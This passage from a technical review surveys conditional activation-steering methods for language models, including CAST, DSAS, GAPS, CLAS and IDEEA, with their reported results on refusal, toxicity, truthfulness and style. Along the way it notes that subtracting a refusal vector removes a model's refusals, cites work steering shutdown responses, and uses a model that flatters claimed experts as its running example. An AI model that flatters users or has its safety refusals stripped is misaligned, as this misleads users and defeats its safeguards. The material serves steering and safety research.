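In a second set of experiments, Lee and colleagues built condition vectors for hate speech, crime planning, sexual content, legal opinions and health advice. They had GPT-4o rewrite Alpaca instructions to fit each category with a similar sentence structure. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" and "Write three actions for a heist". These prompts are a better test than those in the first set because they differ mainly in subject. The researchers built each vector by contrasting 700 prompts from one category with prompts from the other four and the original instructions.

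An engineer can combine conditions with "or", for example by adding the refusal vector if the prompt contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. Each condition keeps its own layer and threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the legal check is at layer 4 and the hate speech check is at layer 7. False alarms add up, so if two conditions each wrongly trigger on 2% of harmless prompts, the combined rule can wrongly trigger on up to 4% of them.

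Subtracting the refusal vector makes a model more willing to answer, so one rule can remove refusals in one category while a second rule adds them in another. Lee and colleagues found that combining rules this way often made the added refusals less reliable, because the rules' conditions could conflict.

Since the rules are ordinary code, they could also use "and" or XOR. A rule for the flattering model could require both a claim of expertise and a request for feedback. Each rule can also have its own behaviour vector, computed only from examples in its context. This would avoid the cancellation that averaging across contexts can cause, provided the engineer knows which contexts to separate.

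Reversing the comparison makes the gate fire on exactly the prompts that did not trigger it before. An engineer can use this to build a health assistant that refuses everything except health questions, without listing all the other subjects. The reversed gates also worked on four categories that Lee and colleagues had not used in training, including gambling and malware.

Reversed gates worked better for categories that were further in meaning from the others, as measured by a separate sentence-embedding model. For example, a model restricted to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions. Five target categories are weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern makes sense for a gate that relies on one direction and one threshold. Claimed expertise may also be a hard condition to gate on, because an essay by a professor and one by a beginner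 can be almost identical in subject.

More data is unlikely to solve this. CAST's performance levelled off early as Lee and colleagues added examples, and they suggest that performance depends mostly on how well the model already represents the condition. A single direction may also be too simple to benefit from much more data, as with most of Braun's steering vectors.

### What a working gate shows about the model

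CAST's results show that early layers contain readable information about the kind of request, and that adding a vector in later layers can produce refusal. They do not show that the model itself stores refusal as a gated behaviour, because CAST adds the gate. Lee and colleagues made Llama 3.1 refuse legal and health questions that it would normally answer. The gate would work equally well under any of the four encodings, as long as the context has a readable direction.

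The behaviour vector is slightly more informative, because it produced refusals of harmful requests even though Lee and colleagues computed it entirely from harmless instructions. At least one refusal direction therefore works for both harmless and harmful requests. However, this shows only that the direction can cause refusal. A model might use another mechanism when it refuses a harmful request without steering.

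### One decision per prompt

The gate switches abruptly at its threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a prompt with a similarity of 0.047 gets the full refusal vector and one with a similarity of 0.049 gets none. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) avoids this by using a probe's output to vary the steering strength.

CAST also decides whether to steer before the model has written anything. If an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer, steering stays off. If CAST turns steering on by mistake, the vector affects the whole answer. *GAPS* (2026) describes CAST as deciding at each token, but the original implementation checks only the prompt.

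Checking the condition once suits refusal, because a model usually refuses in its first few words and the rest of the answer follows from them. Flattery can begin halfway through a reply, or only after a user mentions their qualifications several messages into a conversation. Steering a behaviour like this would require repeating the check at least once per message.

The evidence from the original paper is also narrow. Lee and colleagues steered only one behaviour, refusal. Six of the seven models in their main test had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the seven is recent.

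### Tests on newer models and other behaviours

*C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested CAST on the same five categories in six newer Llama and Gemma models. CAST sometimes worked as well as in the original experiments. With the gate for crime planning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81.8% of crime prompts and 1.8% of harmless ones. With the gate for hate speech, Gemma-2-9B refused 90.2% of hateful prompts, but also 20.4% of harmless ones.

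Other gates failed completely. Llama-3.2-3B refused only 9.8% of sexual prompts, apparently because the gate rarely fired. With the crime gate, Llama-3.2-1B refused 65.4% of crime prompts and 48.6% of harmless ones. Both rates were the same as with the refusal vector always on, so the gate probably fired on every prompt.

Kasliwal and colleagues compared CAST with their own method, which edits the model's weights, and ran each test only once. Some of the gates might have worked with better settings. The failures are consistent with Lee and colleagues' warning that CAST is very sensitive to its layer, threshold and comparison direction.

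*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* used CAST to reduce toxic text in three models. CAST worked well in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Gemma 2 2B, the gate often failed to turn steering on, so toxicity fell only a little, although the model's other abilities did not suffer. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, CAST lowered exam scores and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Larger models may represent the condition more clearly, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

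*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) also applies gating to a less familiar behaviour. A classifier first checks whether a prompt is about shutting the model down, and the system can steer the response only if it is.

### Gates based on nearest neighbours

A condition vector summarises all the examples of a context in one direction, which can discard useful information. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead kept the individual training activations. Their method, K-CAST, finds the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to the new one and takes a majority vote of their labels.

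A nearest-neighbour vote can handle a condition that depends on a product of features, even if the product has no direction of its own. A difference of means would give no condition vector in that case, but a new activation's closest neighbours would still be in the correct group. However, the system has to store the examples and search them for every prompt.

Valentino and colleagues applied K-CAST to a reasoning bias. Models tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is plausible, and to reject a valid one if its conclusion is absurd. The researchers built about 16,000 short arguments, varying validity and plausibility separately. Their steering vector was the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect judgements.

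With no worked examples in the prompt, a fixed vector improved the balance between accuracy and bias in six of eight models, but not in Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B. A negative α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and a positive α on invalid ones, so the researchers used a gate to choose the sign.

In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% when the gate compared two condition vectors, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. With K-CAST, it rose to 92.6%. Bias, measured as the average gap in accuracy between different kinds of argument, fell from 17.5 to 15.7 with condition vectors and to 4.0 with K-CAST. In Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy hardly changed with either gate, and bias fell from 7.1 to 4.4 with condition vectors and to 5.2 with K-CAST.

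These results are weaker evidence for conditional steering than they look, because the gate estimates the same thing the model is asked to judge, which is whether an argument is valid. The steering vector then pushes the model towards the gate's estimate. Much of the improvement may come from the nearest-neighbour vote, so the natural comparison is with using the vote directly as the answer. The training and test arguments also share logical templates, so the nearest neighbours may just be arguments with the same form. The experiment does show that Llama's activations contained information about validity that its answers did not fully reflect.

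The method has not transferred reliably to other tasks. In *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Cho and Kweon (2026) combined a difference-of-means vector with a conditional gate. This combination failed on a task about logical fallacies and worked only under narrow conditions on a controlled set of syllogisms.

Nearest neighbours can also be used to check whether a prompt resembles the data behind the steering vector. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) built a gate that reduces steering when a prompt is far from the examples of unwanted behaviour. They added it to four methods of steering Llama 3.1 8B towards more truthful answers. With the gate, scores on school mathematics and general exam questions stayed close to those of the unsteered model, but the gate lowered scores on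 the measure of truthful and informative answers by 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points.

This gate is useful for limiting side effects because the engineer does not have to describe the context in advance. It would not be enough for the flattering model. It could prevent a flattery vector from being applied to mathematics problems, but a professor's request for feedback on an essay and a beginner's might be equally close to the training examples.

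## Steering strength that varies with the context

CAST adds either the whole behaviour vector or none of it, and decides once per prompt. Other methods compute a strength from the activation at every token:

h' = h + α·g(h)·v

The behaviour vector v stays the same, and g(h) sets how much of it to add. This suits a behaviour that comes and goes within a reply, provided g responds to the right feature of h.

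### Reading the context or the behaviour

For the flattering model, a gate could detect either the context (the user has claimed expertise) or the behaviour (the reply is becoming flattering). A context gate can act before the model has written anything, but the engineer has to know which context matters. The engineer doesn't need to know this to use a behaviour gate, because if the model flatters only users who claim expertise, a gate that fires on flattery will fire only in replies to them.

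Behaviour gates have drawbacks too. If flattery becomes detectable only as the model writes it, a few flattering words will get through. The gate also triggers on flattery that the user asked for, as in a wedding toast. And it can't be used to produce a behaviour in only one context, because a gate that adds the behaviour wherever it is missing will add it in every context.

*One Token Can Be Enough* describes two earlier methods that vary steering strength with the context. Adaptive Activation Steering applies a probe for the wanted concept and steers harder when the probe's score is lower. Dynamic Activation Composition compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the steering vector, and steers weakly where the vector would change them little. The paper's own method, Prefix Steering, adds the vector at the first k positions, starting from the last token of the prompt,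 and then stops, so its strength varies over the reply but does not depend on the context.

### A probe that sets the strength

The method in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, DSAS for short, trains a logistic probe at each layer and uses its output as the gate:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The output lies between 0 and 1, so an activation exactly on the probe's boundary gets half of the vector.

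DSAS needs three small sets of text, with 32 sentences each in the main experiments. Source sentences show the unwanted behaviour, target sentences show the wanted one, and control sentences are text that steering should leave unchanged. The behaviour vector comes from comparing source with target, but the gate is trained to separate source from control. This matters when the target is narrow, such as a set of stock refusals. A gate trained only on source and target would have no ordinary text in its training data, so its output on such text would be unpredictable.

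In one demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless substitute for toxic content. Each control sentence copied the structure of a source sentence, so "The scientific name for the banana plant is Musa" had a counterpart about the domestic cat. In a single example, the vector without a gate made a story that began "Once upon a time" continue as programming code. The gate is meant to prevent such side effects on unrelated text, and with it the text continued as a story even at twice the steering strength.

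The probe is trained on 64 sentences, far fewer than the number of entries in an activation, so a linear classifier could separate them by chance, as in Braun's experiment. DSAS therefore compresses the activations to five principal components before fitting the probe. Nobody has labelled which tokens make a toxic sentence toxic, so DSAS trains the probe on activations averaged over each sentence, then applies it to single tokens.

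That shortcut seems to work for toxicity, but it would be riskier for claimed expertise, because the gate might fire on the words "I am a professor" and not on the reply, where the steering is needed.

The table shows each method's toxicity at the best strength that kept the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text to at most 5% and the drop in exam scores to at most 3%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

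| Toxicity (%) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Fixed vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Same vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

DSAS improved on the fixed vector in all three models. It also improved two other steering methods in all three.

The researchers also trained the gate and the steering operation together. With no penalty for changing the control sentences, the gates settled near 1 for every input, which amounts to having no gate. Training therefore has to include examples where the gate should stay closed.

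If the probe fails completely, its output stays near 0.5 and DSAS applies a fixed vector at half strength, which limits the harm. This would happen if the context were an XOR with no direction of its own. The researchers suggest using a nonlinear classifier in such cases but haven't tested one.

### Checking the sign

A much simpler gate needs no training beyond the behaviour vector. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations instead of adding a vector. They choose a plane that contains the behaviour direction d, and turn the part of the activation that lies in this plane to a chosen angle without changing its length. In the adaptive version, they rotate only activations that point partly along d:

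mask = 1 if d·h > 0, and 0 otherwise

If d = (1, 0) and the target angle is 90 degrees, the activation (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0, 5), while (−3, 4) is unchanged. CAST would treat the two alike, because its similarity doesn't depend on the sign.

The sign is useful only if zero is a sensible boundary. If all activations share a large positive offset along d, the mask lets them all through. Vu and Nguyen avoided this problem because harmful and harmless prompts fell on opposite sides of zero along their refusal direction, which they computed from normalised activations. They add that an engineer can move the threshold.

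It is less clear what the mask detects. Its direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, recorded at the last input token. Models usually refuse harmful prompts, so the direction could represent the harmful request, the coming refusal, or both. The mask therefore acts as both a context gate and a behaviour gate, which becomes a problem when harmfulness and refusal don't coincide, for example when a model refuses a harmless request.

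The mask mattered most in small models. Without it, two 3-billion-parameter models produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, while models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent. The mask made the perplexity of steered text lower, steadier and closer to that of unsteered text.

### A gate for each coordinate

*GAPS* goes further and gates each entry of the activation separately. It argues that a fixed vector shifts thousands of entries, many of which carry no information about the behaviour or already have a suitable value, and that shifting those can only cause side effects.

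The first of its two gates is a separability gate, computed once. For each coordinate, it estimates the AUC, here the probability that an example of the unwanted behaviour has a higher value than an example of the wanted one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the coordinate carries no information on its own. With m unwanted and n wanted examples, chance alone would make the estimate vary around 0.5 with standard deviation

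σ = √((m + n + 1) / (12·m·n))

The gate keeps a coordinate only if its AUC is more than 7σ from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, the AUC must be below 0.39 or above 0.61. The toxicity experiments use 5,000 of each kind, which moves the limits to about 0.46 and 0.54, so fairly weak signals pass.

The second gate, the posterior gate, works at every generated token. It fits one bell curve (Gaussian) to each coordinate's values in the unwanted examples and another to its values in the wanted ones. It then applies the steering vector to a coordinate only if the coordinate's current value is more likely under the unwanted curve. For example, if the unwanted values average 2, the wanted ones average 0 and both have the same spread, the boundary is at 1, so the gate steers a coordinate at 1.5 but leaves one at 0.5 unchanged.

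The full update multiplies everything together, entry by entry:

h' = h + α·g(h)·(separability gate × posterior gate × v)

Here g can be the gate from DSAS or CAST. Because different coordinates switch off at different tokens, the vector that GAPS adds changes direction as well as length. If v = (−2, −1) and the first coordinate's gate is closed, GAPS adds (0, −1). This places GAPS between methods that scale a fixed direction and methods that compute a new one for each context. GAPS tests each coordinate separately, so it can't detect a behaviour that shows only in the product of two coordinates.

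The GAPS tests on toxic prompts used the same limits on perplexity and exam performance as the DSAS table. Of Gemma-3 4B's 5,000 completions in each condition, 6.52% were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with GAPS added to DSAS. The separability gate, which chooses informative coordinates in advance, lowered the rate to 2.06% when used alone. The posterior gate, which checks the current value, had a larger effect, lowering it to 1.26% when used alone.

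The researchers chose the 7σ threshold on this same setting, which might have made the result look slightly better, but the other thresholds they tried, from 5σ to 9σ, gave between 0.40% and 0.70%. The smaller gains elsewhere are a better reason for caution. In Qwen-3 1.7B, GAPS lowered toxicity from 4.06% with DSAS to 2.32%. In a second task, which steered models away from concepts such as footballs and clouds, adding GAPS to CAST reduced mentions from 65% of the unsteered rate to 49% in Gemma-3, but only from 67% to 61% in Qwen-3.

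### Learning the strength from examples of the output

Labelled examples can teach a gate when to steer, but not how hard. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, learn the strength from examples of the output they want. Their method, CLAS, changes the activation at every layer and token:

h' = h + (c·[h, 1])·d

Here d is a behaviour vector of length one, and [h, 1] is the activation with an extra entry equal to 1. The vector c therefore consists of a weight vector w and a constant b, and the strength is w·h + b. Multiplying out gives

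h' = (I + d·wᵀ)·h + b·d

I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. The matrix d·wᵀ has rank one, so multiplying any activation by it gives a multiple of d. The vector w measures something in the activation, and d sets the direction of the resulting change.

Suppose the first coordinate of h represents a claim of expertise and the second represents flattery. Let w = (−2, 0), b = 0 and d = (0, 1). With these values, CLAS subtracts flattery only when the claim is present. It changes a flattering reply to an expert from (1, 3) to (1, 1) and leaves a reply to a beginner at (0, 1).

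Several familiar interventions are special cases:

- If w is zero, CLAS adds a fixed vector, with its own strength at each layer.
- If w = −d and b = 0, it removes the direction d from the activation.
- If w = −d and b is some target t, it sets the component along d to t at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) cites several recent methods with a similar aim.

The last two are behaviour gates because w points along the behaviour direction. If training makes w point along a context feature instead, CLAS is a context gate.

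The steering strength in this formula is a weighted sum with no threshold, so it can't be large only when a user both claims expertise and asks for feedback and zero otherwise. Nonlinear steps elsewhere in the model would have to produce that behaviour. DSAS's strength does have a soft threshold, because it uses a logistic function.

### What CLAS achieved

Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks with four models. In most tasks, the prompt omitted or contradicted the instruction for the wanted behaviour. The school mathematics prompts, for example, instructed the model to give only the final answer, and steering had to make it reason step by step anyway. For each task, they took the direction from a probe trained on up to 200 labelled prompts. They then froze the model and the direction, and fitted c so that the model would assign high probability to ten example completions. They used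 another ten to decide when to stop fitting.

Ten training prompts are very little data for the number of weights in c, which has 4,097 entries at each of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 131,000. The fixed vector used the same direction with one strength for all layers, chosen from 20 candidates by how well the model did on those ten prompts.

The table gives average scores over the 11 tasks, each with 50 test prompts. The random directions are one arbitrary vector per layer.

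| Strength | Direction | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAS | Probe | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| DSAS | Probe | 49.0 | 67.7 | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| One constant, chosen by search | Probe | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| One constant per layer, trained | Probe | 36.1 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| One constant, trained | Probe | 32.1 | 49.0 | 46.3 | 47.6 |
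| CLAS | Random | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| One constant, chosen by search | Random | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |

CLAS beat the fixed vector by 21.4 points in Qwen2.5-7B and by 7.6 to 13.6 points in the Llama models. Retraining it with different random seeds hardly changed its averages.

### How much depends on the direction

The most informative control used random directions. With a fixed random vector, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 32.0, about the same as its unsteered average of 31.8. With learned strengths, random directions raised the average to 72.4, higher than a fixed vector in the proper direction did. In the Llama models, random directions with learned strengths did not beat a fixed vector in the proper direction, but they scored at least about twice as high as fixed random vectors.

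The results for each task, averaged over the four models, show where this happened. The second column gives the advantage of CLAS over a fixed vector when both use the probe's direction. The last two columns give the improvement over the unsteered model.

| Task | CLAS minus fixed vector | CLAS, probe direction | CLAS, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not repeating the answer | +35.3 | +88.8 | +90.3 |
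| Step-by-step reasoning | +34.0 | +52.0 | +50.0 |
| Translation into two languages | +21.8 | +47.3 | +55.8 |
| Correct answers despite instructions | +21.0 | +57.0 | +55.5 |
| First-person summaries | +9.0 | +33.0 | +5.8 |
| Programs in C++ | +5.5 | +62.3 | +62.3 |
| Following unformatted instructions | +3.0 | +22.3 | +2.0 |
| Positive film reviews | +1.5 | +76.5 | +36.5 |
| Refusing toxic requests | −0.5 | +33.5 | +31.5 |
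| Elaborate vocabulary | −4.8 | +70.3 | +7.0 |

In the four tasks where CLAS improved most over a fixed vector, a random direction worked about as well as the probe's. In most of the other tasks, the direction mattered a great deal and learning the strength added little. The exceptions were C++ and refusal, where a random direction was also enough.

The large gains are therefore weak evidence that the direction was meaningful and only its strength was wrong. CLAS can adjust the strength at every layer and token, so it resembles a small fine-tuned addition to the model, and training can find strengths that produce the desired output with almost any direction. Hsu and colleagues argue that CLAS with the probe's direction is still more interpretable, because that direction also detects the concept reliably. But reliable detection doesn't show that the direction is why steering works.

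The style tasks are closer to flattery than the reasoning tasks are. On the style tasks, a fixed vector did about as well as CLAS, within the error expected from 50 prompts per model.

### Context or better tuning of each layer

Unlike the usual fixed vector, CLAS can vary its steering strength with the activation, and the typical strength can differ from layer to layer. The two rows of trained constants in the first CLAS table separate these effects, because they use the same completions and training objective as CLAS. Moving from one constant to one per layer added 3 to 8 points, and letting the strength depend on the activation added another 23 to 37.

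The comparison is slightly unfair to constants because this training objective suits them badly. A single constant scored 16 to 28 points higher when Hsu and colleagues chose it by task success than when it was trained. They didn't search for separate constants at each layer because there are too many combinations. If separate constants improved on a single one by as much under search as under training, they would score about 70 in Qwen2.5-7B, still far below CLAS, but about 81 in Llama-3.1-8B, where CLAS scored 83.6. Tuning the strength at each layer could therefore explain much of CLAS's gain in Llama, but not in Qwen.

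A steering strength that depends on the activation can also vary for reasons other than the context that gates a behaviour, because the activation reflects the prompt, how far the reply has got and what the model has just written. For example, CLAS might learn to steer strongly for the first few tokens of every reply and then stop, whoever the user is. Prefix Steering and a trained strength for each position would both be good controls for this, but Hsu and colleagues tested neither.

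Another of their experiments does show a response to context. They asked for a structured output with three fields, which held two edited versions of a document and an exact copy. Using one sentiment direction, CLAS had to make the first version negative and the second positive, and leave the copy unchanged. It did well on both versions in all four models and copied the text almost perfectly. A constant steering strength could not do this, because it would push the whole output in the same direction. However, the fields are clearly labelled and every training example showed what to do in each, so a claim of expertise several messages earlier would be a harder cue.

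Without such contrasts in training, CLAS isn't reliably selective. Hsu and colleagues steered models towards one task and measured the average change over all 11. CLAS did better than a fixed vector in every model when the task was step-by-step reasoning, but worse in three of four when it was refusing toxic requests. In Llama-3.1-70B, steering towards refusal lowered the average by 30.5 points with CLAS and by 8.0 with a fixed vector. Hsu and colleagues note that some refusals on other tasks are appropriate, but that can't explain an 88-point fall in accuracy on general knowledge questions. The training data for refusal included harmless prompts with normal answers, but ten examples were apparently too few for the gate to learn where to stay closed.

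### Why DSAS helps in some tests and not in others

In the tests by Hsu and colleagues, DSAS was no better than a fixed vector. Across four models and three ways of computing the direction, the difference ranged from −4.7 to +2.6 points. In the toxicity experiments in *GAPS*, however, both DSAS and a version of CAST that checks every token beat a fixed vector at equal fluency. These results don't conflict, because the two sets of experiments addressed different questions.

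Suppose that side effects on ordinary text depend only on the average steering strength there, and that the engineer will accept an average of at most 2. A fixed vector is then limited to a strength of 2 on all text. With a gate that averages 0.25 on ordinary text and 0.75 on toxic text, the engineer can raise the multiplier α to 8. The average strength is still 2 on ordinary text but 6 on toxic text, three times that of the fixed vector at the same fluency.

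If a test contains only prompts that need steering, and side effects on other text don't count, the engineer can raise the fixed vector's strength to 6 and the gate loses its advantage. Most of the 11 tasks are like this. Hsu and colleagues trained the DSAS gate to distinguish a task's prompts from neutral ones, then scored it on prompts where it should nearly always be open.

They explain it differently, saying that DSAS uses one overall strength for all layers and that its gate learns when to steer but not how much. This may explain why CLAS does better than DSAS, but it isn't needed to explain why DSAS merely matches a fixed vector. The best place to look for a benefit from DSAS was their test of side effects on other tasks, which didn't include DSAS.

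Conditional steering doesn't always beat a fixed vector at equal fluency. In the DSAS experiments, Gemma 2 2B was about three times as toxic with CAST as with a fixed vector, because CAST's gate was unreliable.

### Gating several behaviours at once

An engineer may want to control more than one behaviour at once, for example to make a model answer in Korean and with humour. One way to do this is to add both vectors, each with its own gate. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested this with CLAS gates on nine models of 2 to 14 billion parameters in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*.

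They first steered one behaviour at a time, using difference-of-means vectors for nine languages and 14 directions of behaviour. CLAS beat a constant strength in every model, by 1.3 to 21.9 points. They describe the advantage as consistent across behaviours too, but for an informal style the average score fell from 48.1 with a constant strength to 15.4 with CLAS.

They also found that the gates tended to collapse towards very small strengths. To prevent this, they penalised strengths for straying from the best constant, α*:

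loss = prediction error + λ·average of (strength − α*)²

In Llama-3.2-3B, CLAS scored 78.6 with this penalty and 75.3 without it, while a constant steering strength scored 75.2. Without relying on a well-chosen constant, the learned gate scored almost the same as the constant in that model.

Gates that worked separately did much less well together. The researchers combined each language with each of the 14 directions, making 126 pairs, and scored each answer for both behaviours and for relevance. The averages over all nine models were:

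| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one frozen | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |

The formula for CLAS suggests why separate gates interfere. Suppose the first gate's reading is the dot product of the activation with w1, and the second gate adds a strength s along its direction d2. If that addition reaches the next layer intact, it changes the first gate's reading there by s·(w1·d2). The behaviour directions in these models were close to perpendicular, but this term can still be large because it depends on w1 rather than on the first gate's behaviour direction. Joint training lets each gate learn from activations that the other has already changed.

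Joint training also makes the strengths harder to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, separately trained gates had the same sign at 71% of layers and tokens, but jointly trained gates did at only 39%. At most of the rest, one gate steered towards its behaviour while the other steered away from its own. The average product of their magnitudes also rose nearly sixfold. These strengths therefore don't reliably measure how much Korean or humour the reply needed at that point. Joint training seems to have produced a combination of pushes that works, much as CLAS did with random directions.

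The combined gates nevertheless had fewer side effects than constant strengths. Two Llama models averaged 70.7% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning without steering, 63.9% with a jointly gated pair and 41.6% with a pair of constant strengths. Gated steering also kept activations closer to those of a model given the instructions in its prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* treats prompting as a kind of steering with a different strength at each token, and trains its own strengths to reproduce the prompted model's activations.

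These pairs test whether two behaviours can appear together, not whether each appears in its own context. To make a model candid with experts and gentle with beginners, the joint training would need examples of both kinds of user. Every new combination also needs its own training run. Freezing the first gate and training only the second lowers scores by about four points on average, but it preserves a gate that already works.

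## Steering directions that change with the context

A gate such as DSAS or CLAS can strengthen, weaken or reverse a behaviour vector, but everything it adds lies along one line. No gate on a single vector can therefore reproduce a behaviour that shifts activations along different lines in different contexts, as in the earlier example of (2, 1) in context A and (−2, 1) in context B. A gate on the average vector, (0, 1), can match the second coordinate but leaves the first unchanged, so its error is 2 in both contexts. A gate on (1, 0) that can also reverse the sign can match the first coordinate but leaves an error of 1 in the second.

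### One vector per context

The simplest remedy is to compute a separate difference of means in each context and use a probe or condition vector to select which one to add. In the example, the engineer adds (2, 1) in context A and (−2, 1) in context B, which leaves no error if the context is identified correctly.

Adding the wrong vector causes a larger error than adding the average vector. In context A, (−2, 1) misses by 4, while the average misses by 2. The squared errors are 16 and 4, so the rule has to be right more than 75% of the time to have a lower mean squared error than the average. Blending the vectors, weighted by the probability of each context, is safer. If a probe gives context A a probability of 0.9, the engineer adds 0.9·(2, 1) + 0.1·(−2, 1) = (1.6, 1). At a probability of 0.5, the blend is the average vector.

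Separate vectors also need more data. Splitting 600 examples among three contexts leaves 200 for each vector, making it about 1.7 times as noisy as one computed from all 600. Choosing the contexts is easiest when the categories are obvious, as with kinds of unsafe request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) computed category-specific activations for these.

### Clusters in place of labelled contexts

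Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, look for the contexts automatically. They compare the best steering direction to a gradient, which varies from input to input even when the goal stays the same. (The gradient of a nonlinear probe can itself serve as a steering direction.) IDEEA works on the outputs of individual attention heads:

1. Record each head's activation at the last token of positive examples, such as true answers, and negative ones, such as false answers.
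2. Fit a linear probe to each head and keep the heads with the most accurate probes. Many of the others are close to chance.
3. Use k-means, which groups nearby points, to split the positive activations into between two and six clusters. Split the negative activations into the same number.
4. Pair each negative cluster with one positive cluster. Each pair gives a direction, from the negative centre to the positive centre. Of all the possible pairings (720 for six clusters), keep the one whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity with each other.
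5. While the model generates, choose one of these directions for each head at each token. The "min-perp" rule picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the current activation, to preserve as much of its meaning as possible. The "nearest-cluster" rule picks the direction belonging to the closest centre.

Step 4 rewards agreement between directions, so it could favour the wrong pairing when a behaviour's direction reverses between contexts. Suppose candid replies sit at (0, 0) in context A and (1, 0) in context B. With the shifts from the example, flattering replies sit at (2, 1) in A and (−1, 1) in B. The correct pairing gives two directions with a cosine of −0.6. The swapped pairing gives (−1, 1) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0, so IDEEA would keep the swapped pairing. If the contexts were further apart, with B's candid replies at (10, 0), IDEEA would keep the correct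 one.

The restriction improved scores in all six models. When Wang and colleagues instead let each input combine its nearest negative centre with its nearest positive centre, scores averaged 3.3 points lower than with the nearest-cluster rule.

Their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They fitted the directions on half the questions and computed the score by multiplying the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones. The table compares IDEEA with two kinds of fixed vector. Inference-time intervention (ITI) adds one vector at each selected attention head, and contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a difference of means to the residual stream.

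| Truthful × informative (%) | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | IDEEA (min-perp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 75.7 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 29.4 | 57.2 |

ITI is the closest comparison, since it also steers selected attention heads. IDEEA clearly beat ITI in four models and scored one or two points lower in the others.

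IDEEA improved on the unsteered models by an average of 34.2%, compared with 16.2% for ITI and 10.8% for CAA. These averages exaggerate IDEEA's advantage, because much of its gain comes from Gemma 2 2B, whose very low score doubled. Without that model, the averages are about 20% for IDEEA, 6% for ITI and 12% for CAA. SEA, which applies the same pair of projections to every input, then averages 21%, slightly more than IDEEA.

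Wang and colleagues suggest that truthful answers include confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that steering with a single direction tends to push the model into refusing. But in Llama 2 7B, refusals fell from 36.5% of answers without steering to 30.6% with ITI and 15.4% with CAA, which uses a single direction. IDEEA reduced them further, to 8.1%.

Results on other tasks were mixed. When Llama 3 8B had to turn left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones, min-perp succeeded 50.6% of the time and CAA 45.6%, a gap well within the variation between test splits. On prompts designed to elicit toxic text, min-perp and ITI both gave about 79% safe answers, while the nearest-cluster rule gave 84.7%.

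### Scaling the input's own activations

Another approach takes the steering vector from the input itself. Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, call their version SADI. They average the differences between activations for right and wrong answers across all layers, then build a mask M that is 1 for the elements that differ most and 0 for the rest. Multiplying entry by entry, the update is

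h' = h + δ·(M × h)

With the mask M = (1, 1, 0) and δ = 0.5, the activation (3, −2, 1) becomes (4.5, −3, 1), while (−3, −2, 1) becomes (−4.5, −3, 1). The first coordinate moves in opposite directions for the two inputs. SADI learns only the mask. On one dataset, it reached its best result with 150 pairs of answers.

However, the mask does not record whether right answers have higher or lower values than wrong ones at each coordinate. SADI therefore amplifies the input's existing activation, even when this moves it further from the right answers. For example, if a coordinate averages 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, SADI moves an input at −1 to −1.5.

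Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, try to fix this with AUSteer, which changes at most 100 coordinates. For each coordinate, they count how often the right answer in a pair has the higher value. If it does in 900 of 1,000 pairs, AUSteer can multiply the coordinate by 1 + 0.9α, or by 1 − 0.9α if the wrong answer is higher in 900. It steers the coordinates with the most lopsided counts. Counts are comparable across layers, whereas raw differences tend to grow with depth. The researchers used up to 1,000 pairs per task, though 300 to 500 did about as well.

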